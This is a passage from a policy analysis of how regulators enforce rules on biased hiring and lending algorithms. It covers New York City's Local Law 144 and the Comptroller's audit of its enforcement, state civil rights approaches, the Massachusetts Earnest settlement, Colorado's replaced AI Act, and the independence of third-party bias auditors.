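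The agency sought outside expertise to write its rules, consulting the city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) and holding public hearings. It also held roundtables with auditors, business groups and civil rights advocates. Once the rules were in place, it told community groups and business associations about the law and took what Mayuga called an "education-first approach".

The committee was also considering a bill that would have put the DCWP on a task force about AI and city workers. Mayuga deferred to OTI on the administration's position and repeated that the DCWP was not an expert. The New York City Council eventually passed a different version, *Local Law 25* (2026), which leaves Local Law 144 unchanged and assigns the city's technology department to study how hiring tools and other algorithms affect city employees.

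Mayuga told the committee that the DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints about Local Law 144. This is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law, because those that did least to comply were the least likely to attract a complaint the agency could use. The DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the hiring tool, along with any notice they received. An applicant whose employer ignored the law would have received no notice, and would probably not know the tool's name or even that the employer had used one.

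### What the Comptroller's auditors found

On December 2, 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office published an audit of the DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 through June 2025. The auditors concluded that the enforcement system was "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an alert from the law firm DLA Piper.

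The most detailed account of the audit is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of DCI Consulting Group. DCI sells bias audits under Local Law 144 and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Both DCI and DLA Piper, which advises employers, gain business if employers expect tougher enforcement. That is a reason to discount both firms' predictions, but it matters less for the audit's main numbers, on which their accounts agree.

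The auditors interviewed staff at the DCWP, OTI and the city's Commission on Human Rights, and read the DCWP's policies. They phoned 311, the city's information and complaint line, with test complaints about hiring tools, and tried the online complaint process. They also checked the DCWP's review of 32 companies, and searched recent federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for employers and vendors that the law might cover.

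When test callers tried to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Operators often sent the caller to another agency, and one told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools.

Some of this confusion comes from how the city divides the work between the DCWP and the Commission on Human Rights. A complaint that a computer program unfairly rejected an application could belong to either agency, and a 311 operator, who takes calls on many subjects, would need to know what to ask to identify the right one.

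The auditors counted only two complaints about hiring tools in the two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), a local news article written with AI assistance. That count fits Mayuga's testimony but fits less well with Timko and Schmidt's summary, in which many complaints were unresolved or poorly reviewed.

If the figure of two complaints is right, lost calls can't be the main reason it is so low. If everyone who tried to complain used the phone, and their calls got through as often as the test calls did, two complaints would mean about eight attempts, which is still almost none for a city with millions of workers. Fixing the phone line is worth doing, but most applicants probably never knew they had anything to complain about.

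The DCWP took the 32 companies it reviewed from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with posted bias audits. DCWP staff found one problem among the 32. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and public posting.

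*CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill*, a local newspaper report by Harmalkar, describes the 17 problems as affecting more than half of the 32 audits. That would be true only if no company had more than one. If some had three, the 17 could come from as few as six companies. They are also only potential violations, because nobody has fully investigated them and some employers may have had a good explanation.

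Even so, the difference between 1 and 17 is hard to explain by judgment alone, because some defects in published audits are easy to see. Gerchick and colleagues found missing start dates, which a reviewer can catch with a list of requirements, and impact ratios above 1, which a reviewer can catch with some arithmetic.

The DCWP had a formal guide for such reviews, the Enforcement Workbook, but its staff did not use it for the 32 companies, according to DLA Piper. They also did not consult OTI, whose technical staff had helped write the rules, about possible violations. So the lack of expertise that Mayuga described explains only part of the failure. One possible reason they didn't ask for help is that they didn't notice anything odd about results such as an impact ratio of 1.2.

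All 32 companies in the two reviews had published a bias audit, so neither review could identify an employer that had not.

### The DCWP's reply

The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It still agreed to adopt 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The table lists the main recommendations as Timko and Schmidt describe them.

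| Recommendation | DCWP's response |
| --- | --- |
| Give the public clear instructions for complaining about hiring tools | Accepted |
| Train staff across divisions and track each complaint from intake to enforcement | Accepted |
| Consult OTI and review bias audits more thoroughly | Accepted |
| Monitor whether employers get a new audit each year | Accepted |
| Use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and system documents in investigations | Accepted |
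| Find out why so few people complain | Declined |
| Set up ways to look for violations that nobody has complained about | Declined |
| Fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors found | Declined, though the agency may review some |

One of the three "declined" recommendations is presumably the one that the DCWP accepted in part, since only two of the 13 remain without it.

The agency's point about resources is reasonable. It enforces many other laws, including those on sick leave and delivery workers' pay, and checking hiring websites would leave its staff less time to recover missing wages. Its point about evidence is much weaker. The agency relied mainly on complaints for evidence, yet it declined to find out why so few arrived, even after the auditors had shown that most test complaints were misdirected.

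The two refusals to look further also create a bad incentive. Under the changes the DCWP accepted, employers that post a bias audit can expect closer reading of it, while those that post nothing are about as safe as before. A company with a mediocre audit might sensibly decide that publishing it is riskier than withholding it.

The DCWP could look for violations by writing to the 12 organizations that published an audit in 2023 but no follow-up in 2024 and asking each whether it still uses the tool. This would take one employee a few days and require no statistics. The agency has promised to monitor the yearly requirement, which could lead it to make similar checks, at least on employers that have published an audit before.

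### Can the DCWP act without a complaint?

Published accounts differ on whether Local Law 144 allows the DCWP to look for violations proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the agency no power to do so. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the agency rarely uses it.

The legal texts mostly support the Comptroller. New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) has no provision on investigations by the DCWP, so Wright and colleagues are right about the law taken alone. But the law doesn't require the city to wait for a complaint, and it allows the city's lawyers to go to court to correct any violation. The power to investigate comes from the New York City Charter, the city's basic law. Under the charter, the DCWP's commissioner enforces the city's labor laws and, in doing so, may serve subpoenas, take testimony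 and conduct investigations "in response to complaints or upon his or her own initiative".

The DCWP's refusal to search was therefore a choice about priorities. The agency could pick an employer that has posted nothing, ask what software it uses to screen applicants and how much weight recruiters give the score, and subpoena the records if it gets no answer. It would then know whether the law covers that employer and, if so, whether the employer is complying. Checking the whole city this way would be slow because no agency has a list of employers that use hiring software, but a random sample of 50 large employers would give the first real estimate of how many the law covers and how many of those comply.

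The DCWP can also impose fines through the city's administrative tribunals without going to court first. DCWP's *Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters* (2022), a rule that also covers hiring tools, set a schedule of penalties. The penalties run from $375 to $1,500 per violation, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023).

Under the law's wording, employers may face larger fines for failing to give notice than for skipping an audit. Failure to notify a candidate is a separate violation, and every violation after the first day carries a fine of $500 to $1,500. Suppose an employer screens 2,000 city residents over a year without telling them. If the DCWP counted each person as a violation, the fines could total about $1 million to $3 million, compared with a maximum of $546,500 for going a year without an audit. The employer would surely contest that count, since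 a single notice on its website would have covered everyone. But checking for a notice takes no technical skill, so an agency without data scientists can enforce this part of the law more easily than the rest.

The DCWP took some action during the period the Comptroller examined. Timko and Schmidt report that enforcement actions were rare and poorly documented, and that the agency did not check whether employers had fixed the problems. The companies' names and the kind of action are not public.

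### A tougher commissioner in 2026

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and chose Samuel Levine to run the DCWP. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where the work included claims of AI-driven discrimination, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). On paper, this experience prepared him well to enforce a law on biased hiring software.

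The new mayor's first orders to the agency, however, concerned hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Within weeks the DCWP had banned hidden hotel fees, sued a food delivery company and its chief executive over couriers' pay, and announced a settlement of more than $5 million with other delivery platforms. It also won a judgment against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees, with more than $2.2 million in penalties and nearly $1 million in restitution. Local Law 144 also covers employment agencies, but that case did not involve software.

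In May 2026 Levine reviewed the agency's work for the city council. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) names about a dozen companies the DCWP had acted against or settled with, and describes a "compliance blitz" of notices reminding various industries of their legal duties. Levine told the council that the first of many new staff positions would go to implementing major new laws. The testimony does not mention Local Law 144, which was then about four and a half years old.

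The agency has also gained the kind of staff it lacked in 2023. WilmerHale expects the DCWP's new Research and Analytics Division, along with more money and people, to let the agency pursue complex investigations that depend on data. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*, from October 2026, reported that the division had helped to recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers. The division's leader, Sam Krinsky, planned to use analytics to strengthen the city's wage and hour enforcement.

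Analysts who can work through a delivery company's pay records could also recompute the ratios in a bias audit. The DCWP may not ask them to, because wage cases suit the agency better. The city sets a minimum pay rate, so an analyst can compare it with what workers received, and the company owes them the difference. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, and a missing audit leaves no obvious sum to return to anyone. The DoorDash recovery was also about 240 times the maximum city fine for an employer that goes a year without an audit. In testimony, Levine measured the agency's success largely in dollars recovered, and by that measure hiring audits will always look like a poor use of staff.

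The city has shown some signs of more interest in AI. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early concerns and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The DCWP supported a ban on personalized pricing, which the council passed, and has proposed rules on AI chatbots. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine also gave a speech in the autumn on the administration's plans for AI. The speech stressed enforcing existing laws, which would include Local Law 144.

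The Comptroller's audit has also led to a bill, which Council Member Julie Won introduced in May 2026. It would create an office of AI oversight inside the DCWP. The office's director would run an online complaint portal, warn the public about harmful uses of AI, and recommend enforcement actions and new rules. The office would take complaints about AI that breaks consumer protection laws, according to the summary in *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) on intro.nyc, a site that tracks council bills. Hoodline reported that the bill covers hiring, but it is unclear from the summary whether Local Law 144 counts as a consumer protection law. The office would also depend mainly on complaints, the weakness the auditors criticized most. The bill was still in committee in June.

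Local Law 144 had no known amendment by early December 2026. In August, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still offered the 2023 rule and FAQ and still gave July 5, 2023, as the date enforcement "will begin." It also listed the three kinds of violation that people can report and linked to an online form that requires no account. The auditors had found no such explicit guidance, so DCWP may have carried out at least that recommendation.

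The DCWP under Levine publicizes its cases energetically, so its silence about Local Law 144 is more telling than the Colorado Division of Insurance's silence about its filings. A private settlement or warning letter could still have escaped notice, but lawyers who follow the subject don't seem to have heard of a case either. In their August review of AI employment law, Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers at Nelson Mullins, chose the Comptroller's audit as the development to report for Local Law 144.

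## What have state civil rights agencies done about biased algorithms?

State civil rights agencies have mostly applied existing discrimination law to software without requiring anyone to test it. In California, Illinois and New Jersey, an employer can be liable for a biased hiring tool even if nobody intended the bias, but a case usually begins only when someone complains. The best-documented state case came instead from the consumer protection staff of the Massachusetts attorney general, who reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in 2025.

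### What California, Illinois and New Jersey require

California's civil rights department held a hearing on algorithms and bias in April 2021 (California Civil Rights Department, *CRD Automated Decision Regulations Initial Statement*, 2024), and the resulting rules took effect in October 2025. The California Civil Rights Council, which wrote the rules, describes them as clarifying how existing law applies to automated decisions (*Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025). They cover employers with at least five workers (Manatt, *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*). An employer may not use an automated system that discriminates against a protected group, and it must keep its records for four years. A vendor that screens applicants for an employer can count as the employer's agent (Ward, *What Employers Should Know About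 Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1*, 2025).

Lawyers have described the testing rules in California's AI employment regulations differently. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025), in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, list anti-bias testing among the requirements. Foley's *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI* quotes weaker wording, which makes "evidence, or the lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing" relevant to a discrimination claim, along with the testing's quality, recency and results and the employer's response. An employer can therefore legally skip testing, but a worker who sues can point to the omission. Bloomberg Government describes this effect in the title of its article, *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits*.

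Testing can also hurt an employer. If a company finds that its tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 and replaces it, the test is good evidence that the company took care, but if it keeps the tool, the test is evidence that it knew about the gap. California's approach seems to give employers a better incentive than New York City's, where an employer has to publish a bad ratio even if it promptly fixes the problem. But the results stay private unless there is a case, so Californians can't see how many employers test. By July 2026 state legislators were considering bills that would require testing (PYMNTS, *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias*, 2026).

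Since January 2026, Illinois's amended Human Rights Act has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions (Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment*). The act doesn't prescribe any steps to prevent discriminatory results, according to Foley's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment*.

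The Illinois Department of Human Rights proposed detailed rules for the notice in May 2026. Its *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026) would have required employers to name the software's developer and product, the decisions it affected, the data it used and the types of job involved. Employers would have had to include this information in each job posting and behind a link on their homepage, and to keep hiring records for three years instead of one.

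The draft covered any AI output that "influences or facilitates" an employment decision. New York City's law is much narrower, and doesn't apply to employers that give a tool's score no more weight than their other criteria. Naming the product would also have helped with complaints, since New York's DCWP asks people for the tool's name, which they seldom know.

The Illinois Department of Human Rights withdrew its proposed rules within weeks and canceled the public hearing. Ogletree (2026) reported that the department cited a need to work with other state agencies. The department called the withdrawal temporary, and the statute's duties still apply (Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026)). Illinois employers therefore had to give a notice without knowing what it should contain.

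New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights, part of the attorney general's office, issued guidance in January 2025 explaining that the state's Law Against Discrimination covers automated tools, including those an employer bought from a vendor, and that disparate impact alone can break the law. The guidance added no new duties. In December 2025 the Division wrote the disparate-impact standard into its rules, which follow roughly the same three steps as a Title VII case. Neither the guidance nor the rules require regular audits.

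| Place | Duties beyond not discriminating | Testing | Who investigates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Keep records for four years | Optional, but can help or hurt the employer in a case | Civil Rights Department |
| Illinois | Tell workers about AI use | Not required | Department of Human Rights |
| New Jersey | None specific to software | Not required | Division on Civil Rights |
| New York City | Publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants | Required | DCWP |

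In the three states, people can also sue the employer themselves. Unlike the DCWP, the state agencies can judge whether an employer discriminated, but they don't regularly receive information about anyone's software.

### The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest

Earnest makes and refinances student loans. Its models scored applicants and recommended whether to approve them and at what interest rate. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office investigated the company under the state's consumer protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement filed in court, sets out the allegations, all of which Earnest denied.

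Until September 2017, the model for refinancing used the average default rate at an applicant's college. Of two applicants with the same income and credit history, one from a college where 12% of borrowers default would get a lower score than one from a college where 3% do. The office alleged that this variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, though the settlement doesn't give the size of the gap.

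Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card, before considering whether the person could repay. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model, for example to offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and they discussed their own biases in internal messages. Earnest designed a later model at least partly to reproduce these decisions, according to the office.

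The office also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, and it treated that failure as an unfair practice in its own right. Earnest's policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with fair lending rules, but its compliance officer had never received one.

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using college default rates, school rankings and the immigration rule. It must test its models and automatic rejection rules every year and after events such as a model update. It must also keep an inventory of its models, with their training data, parameters and test results. For each application, it must store the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and any later default. The office can request the raw data on Massachusetts customers. It also receives an initial compliance report, then one each year for three years.

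The terms of the Earnest settlement are stricter than anything Colorado requires of insurers, whose annual reports can still leave out testing. But the settlement applies to only one company and lets Earnest choose the testing method. A settlement in which the company denies the allegations also doesn't bind courts in later cases.

The case may not have needed a technical team. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) credits two lawyers, a paralegal and an investigator. Others may have helped, particularly with the comparison by race, because US lenders generally can't ask student borrowers their race. But most of the allegations could rest on documents that investigators used to reading company files could have found, such as policies, chat messages and the list of rejection reasons in Earnest's database.

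The office hasn't explained in either document what prompted the investigation. It might have been a complaint, a tip from an employee, or the office's own interest in student lending. Whether other states could repeat the case depends partly on how Massachusetts chose its target. Earnest had stopped using the college variable almost eight years before the settlement, so whatever led the office to the company was slow.

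### What the federal retreat left to the states

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact enforcement. The EEOC then told its staff to close charges based only on unequal effects by the end of September. Software is most likely to produce this type of case. Workers can still bring these cases under Title VII, but without the federal investigators who could demand an employer's records at no cost to the worker.

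Law firms saw the Earnest settlement as a sign that states would step in. Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) made this point in the title of *Disparate Impact Lives*, and Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* linked the settlement to the cutback in federal enforcement. States can replace federal investigators only where state law covers unintended discrimination and an agency chooses to enforce it. Elsewhere, workers have to rely on private lawsuits.

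State cases can also depend on federal law. Massachusetts alleged that the college variable violated state law because it violated the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It separately alleged that the variable was an unfair practice under state law. The first claim depends on the federal act covering unequal effects, which the administration disputes, but the second could succeed even if the act doesn't cover them. New Jersey's rules offer similar protection by putting the standard in state law.

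According to Levy, the White House said its campaign against state AI laws would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers. An attorney general who uses a decades-old consumer statute against a biased model is therefore probably safer from that campaign than one who uses a new AI law, though the administration might not accept that a disparate-impact case is consumer protection.

### What became of Colorado's general AI law

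Colorado had planned to go much further than these states. Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, would have extended rules a bit like the state's insurance regulation to AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, health care and other important matters. Companies would have had to take care to avoid discrimination, run risk management programs and assess their systems' impact. Developers would have had to report credible evidence of discrimination to the attorney general, who could have sought up to $20,000 per violation.

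Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, never enforced the law. Legislators postponed its main duties from February to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. Later that month a federal court ordered Weiser not to enforce the law until he had completed his rules and the court had ruled in the case (Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026)). On May 1 legislators introduced a replacement bill, which passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14.

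Colorado's new law drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with the required risk programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days, and they can ask to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider (Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026)). Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The law creates no new right for individuals to sue.

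The cost of enforcement probably played little part in Colorado's repeal of its AI Act, because the state had never budgeted for enforcement. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) estimated that the attorney general's staff could review complaints within existing funds, and assumed that companies would obey the law. State officials said they were concerned about innovation and competition. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cited fears of overregulation and the Trump administration's pressure on state AI laws.

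The cost of complying mattered more, and the state faced some of it. The courts asked for 7.6 positions and about $674,000 for the first year, mostly for probation services, which use software to score people's risk. The legislature's analysts thought the courts were reading the law too broadly. Legislators eventually funded half a position, and by September 2025 no other agency had received dedicated money to comply (Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025)).

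The replacement law came with $46,190 to pay for 0.4 of a lawyer's position for one year to write rules. The original estimate was $100,403 and 0.8 of a position, but the attorney general's department revised it, according to the Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026). There is no money for enforcing the law after that, so staff will handle complaints alongside the other deceptive trade practice complaints they receive.

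Colorado's attorney general released draft rules in October 2026 and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least 12 months after the final rules. The Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). It requires the attorney general to report enforcement actions to legislators every year from 2028, so the public should be able to learn whether there have been any.

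### Can complaints uncover a biased algorithm?

Critics argue that complaint-based enforcement can't work for software because applicants see only their own results. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. At the white applicants' rate, it would have rejected 50 Black applicants instead of 60. The gap accounts for 10 of the 60 rejections, but all 60 people get the same email, and nobody can say which 10 would otherwise have advanced.

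The Stanford study of 4 million job applications estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the vendor's software had recommended all racial groups at equal rates, PYMNTS reported. The researchers could make this estimate only because they had records from 150 employers. New York's two recorded complaints in two years also fit the critics' argument.

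Defenders of the system reply that an agency can subpoena records that an applicant can't see, and that private lawyers can get the same records through a lawsuit. Some cases have succeeded this way. The table lists a federal case and two private lawsuits in addition to Earnest. All four companies denied discriminating.

| Case | Alleged bias | How it came to light | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
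| *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* | Hiring software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over | An applicant applied twice with different birth dates, and only the younger version got an interview | $365,000 settlement, 2023 |
| *Louis v. SafeRent* | A tenant-screening score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers | A landlord's email told a renter that a screening service had turned her down | Settlement of about $2.3 million, 2024 |
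| *Mobley v. Workday* | Screening software disadvantaged applicants over 40, among others | A man received more than 100 rejections, one of them less than an hour after applying in the middle of the night | In May 2025 a judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants |
| Earnest | A lending model and rejection rules disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and noncitizen borrowers | Not public | $2.5 million settlement, 2025 |

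In the three cases with a known origin, somebody had an unusual clue. The iTutorGroup applicant could expose the software with two applications because the software allegedly applied a fixed age limit. If a tool instead advances 50% of one group and 40% of another, a tester would need nearly 400 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Complaints can therefore find crude rules, but they will miss most of the moderate gaps that a bias audit is meant to measure.

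Subpoenas are powerful once an agency has picked a company to investigate, as the Earnest case showed, but they don't help it choose one. Private lawyers have the same problem, and they also need a case large enough to cover its costs. The Workday suit took more than two years to reach the stage shown in the table.

Better notices, as in Illinois and Colorado, would give more people a reason to ask questions, but a notice can give the wrong reason. Federal law already entitles rejected borrowers to the specific reasons. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest's staff picked reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes left out factors the models used, including the college default rate. When the real reason was missing, they chose another. A borrower rejected because of that rate could have received a letter giving a different reason, and so would have had no cause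 to question it.

The defenders' reply is more convincing if agencies don't wait for complaints. Regular audits are one alternative, but New York's have led to no publicly known penalties, while the Earnest investigation changed how a company lends. A civil rights agency could combine the two approaches by asking a few large employers each year for their applicants' race, sex and results, and calculating the impact ratios itself. California requires employers to keep records for four years, so many there should already have the data, and the agency could do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet.

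## How far can regulators rely on third-party auditors?

Regulators can leave the measuring to outside auditors, but only if somebody checks the auditors' work. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that cut false reports by about 80% by changing who chose and paid the auditors and having other experts repeat some of the measurements. New York City's law on hiring algorithms includes none of these safeguards.

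### Who hires the auditor?

An outside expert can work for the company or for the regulator. In New York City, the employer or its software vendor picks the auditor, agrees on a fee and receives the results. For its car insurance study, the District of Columbia's insurance department hired the consultancy ORCAA itself and ordered 23 insurers to supply the data.

An expert working for the regulator can see records that the regulator has the legal power to demand, while an employer's auditor sees only what the employer and vendor agree to share. The regulator can also collect the same data from every company and compare them. But the public has to pay, and the regulator needs someone who can write the contract and judge the result.

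A regulator could choose the auditor even if the company pays for the audit, so that the auditor would have little reason to please the company.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a scale from 0 to 3 for who controls the auditor. A company that reviews itself gets 0, and a second team in the same reporting line gets 1. A separate firm that the company pays gets 2, which is where most algorithm audits would fall. An auditor gets 3 if someone else appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. They designed the scale for audits of AI agents, but it also fits here. New York's audits would get 2 and the District's study would get 3.

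They also grade whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. The District's study would do badly on this measure because nobody audited the data the insurers submitted, and an audit's overall grade is the lowest of its individual grades. Hiring the expert directly does not help a regulator much if the company still controls the evidence.

### New York City's independence test

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an independent auditor as one who can exercise "objective and impartial judgment". It disqualifies anyone who:

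- has ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool;
- has an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor at any point during the audit; or
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them during the audit.

The test covers jobs and investments but not ordinary business ties. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, because otherwise no auditor an employer hired would qualify. The auditor can sell the employer other services that don't involve the tool, audit it year after year, and take a job there the week after the audit ends.

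The city doesn't license auditors, and DCWP doesn't approve them or keep a list, so anyone who passes the test can do the work, whatever their training.

The rules also leave most of the method to the auditor. They prescribe minimum calculations, but according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the auditor decides how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor can also limit the data to one region or period, though the published summary should explain why. Suppose 500 white and 500 Black applicants apply in each quarter of a year. The tool advances 250 white applicants every quarter, and 170, 180, 235 and 175 Black applicants in the four quarters. The impact ratio for the year is 0.76, but an audit of only the third quarter would report 0.94.

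Nobody has to review the auditor's work. Employers post a summary on their own websites and don't file the audit with the city. The law penalizes employers, not auditors, so a careless auditor risks little more than its reputation.

### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023, just after enforcement began. They also analyzed 46 public comments on the last draft of the city's rules, including some that members of their team had submitted.

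The comments show how the law's scope became so narrow. Vendors and hiring platforms complained that the draft was too broad, and one platform wanted internal teams to do the audits. Civil society groups wanted to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves, but the city kept it. Several auditors then found that clients first asked whether an audit was worth the money. An auditor earns a fee only if the employer decides that the law applies, so on this point the auditor's interest conflicts with the client's and matches the public's.

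The interviewees didn't agree on what an auditor is. Some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, and some prepared clients for an audit. Others advised on fixing problems, or certified audits that someone else had done. Two said that helping companies prepare paid better than auditing, and refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor shouldn't give advice. Another argued that working closely with clients improved the clients' data and therefore the audit. An auditor who has spent months improving a client's system probably understands it better, but may also be reluctant to report that it still doesn't work.

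Clients resisted bad news, and one auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, starting with a claim that they must have sent the wrong data. Another said that clients who didn't record race or sex believed this made bias impossible. Some auditors inferred race or sex from names, though the city forbids it, and one client assumed that half of its applicants were women.

The interviews also suggest that an auditor could easily cheat. One auditor said of a client's data that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that the firm would never do so. No interviewee is reported to have changed a result under pressure, though an auditor who had would be unlikely to mention it. Some auditors who had published reports declined to be interviewed.

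### Why an employer's auditor may never see the model

New York City put the legal duty on employers partly because most vendors are based outside its jurisdiction. An employer that rents hiring software usually sees only the scores. The vendor keeps the model, which it may consider a trade secret, and may also hold the applicants' records. The auditor's contract is with the employer, so the employer has to persuade the vendor to cooperate.

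Auditors told Groves and colleagues that getting data was one of their biggest obstacles. Non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors blocked some requests. Vendors often gave auditors a controlled connection to a limited set of data, and one auditor described having to be aggressive to get enough for a proper audit.

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from a table of each applicant's race, sex and score, so an audit can comply fully with the law without anyone looking inside the software. But an auditor who has only the table can't easily explain a gap between groups or confirm that the vendor hasn't updated the model since the scores were produced. The auditor may also have no way of knowing whether the vendor left out some applicants.

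The researchers also recommend putting audit duties on vendors and hiring platforms. One interviewee suggested that vendors publish the audits of every employer that uses their tools. Illinois has avoided the problem for large AI developers, because the company that hires the auditor also builds the model. According to DLA Piper (2026), the state's law gives the auditor access to all necessary materials and requires the auditor to be independent and suitably experienced.

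### The conflict of interest, step by step

The case against letting companies hire their own auditors runs as follows:

1. The company chooses the auditor and pays the fee.
2. The company prefers a good result.
3. The auditor wants the company to hire it again.
4. Nobody who could punish the auditor is likely to notice a flattering report.
5. So audits will tend to flatter the companies that pay for them.

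New York's law lets employers choose their own auditors. Employers almost certainly prefer a good result, since a bad one could help someone suing them. Some want to know the truth privately so they can fix the tool, but even they would rather have a good number on their website.

It is less certain whether auditors give in to pressure from their clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI, argues that paying auditors the same whatever they find isn't enough, because they may still expect future work to depend on the result. But an auditor could lose its reputation if its clients later lose a lawsuit. Duflo and colleagues think reputation is a better check on auditors when a few firms dominate a market, as in New York, where three auditors produced more than half of the published reports. Even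 then, they add, recent American experience suggests that reputation won't keep reporting reliable without oversight.

Oversight has been weak in New York. DCWP's staff reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Journalists, researchers and lawyers can read the published audits, but they can't see the underlying data.

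An employer in New York doesn't need a lenient auditor to avoid publishing a bad result. It can pay for an honest audit and then not publish it, as some have done. No auditor is publicly known to have falsified a result for a New York client.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat's system already had more safeguards than New York's. The state pollution board certified auditors and made them renew every two years. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row. Auditors filed reports with the board in a fixed format and could lose their certification for inaccurate ones.

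Plants still shopped around for auditors. They reported paying about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around two cities. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers moved a random half of them to a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
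- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
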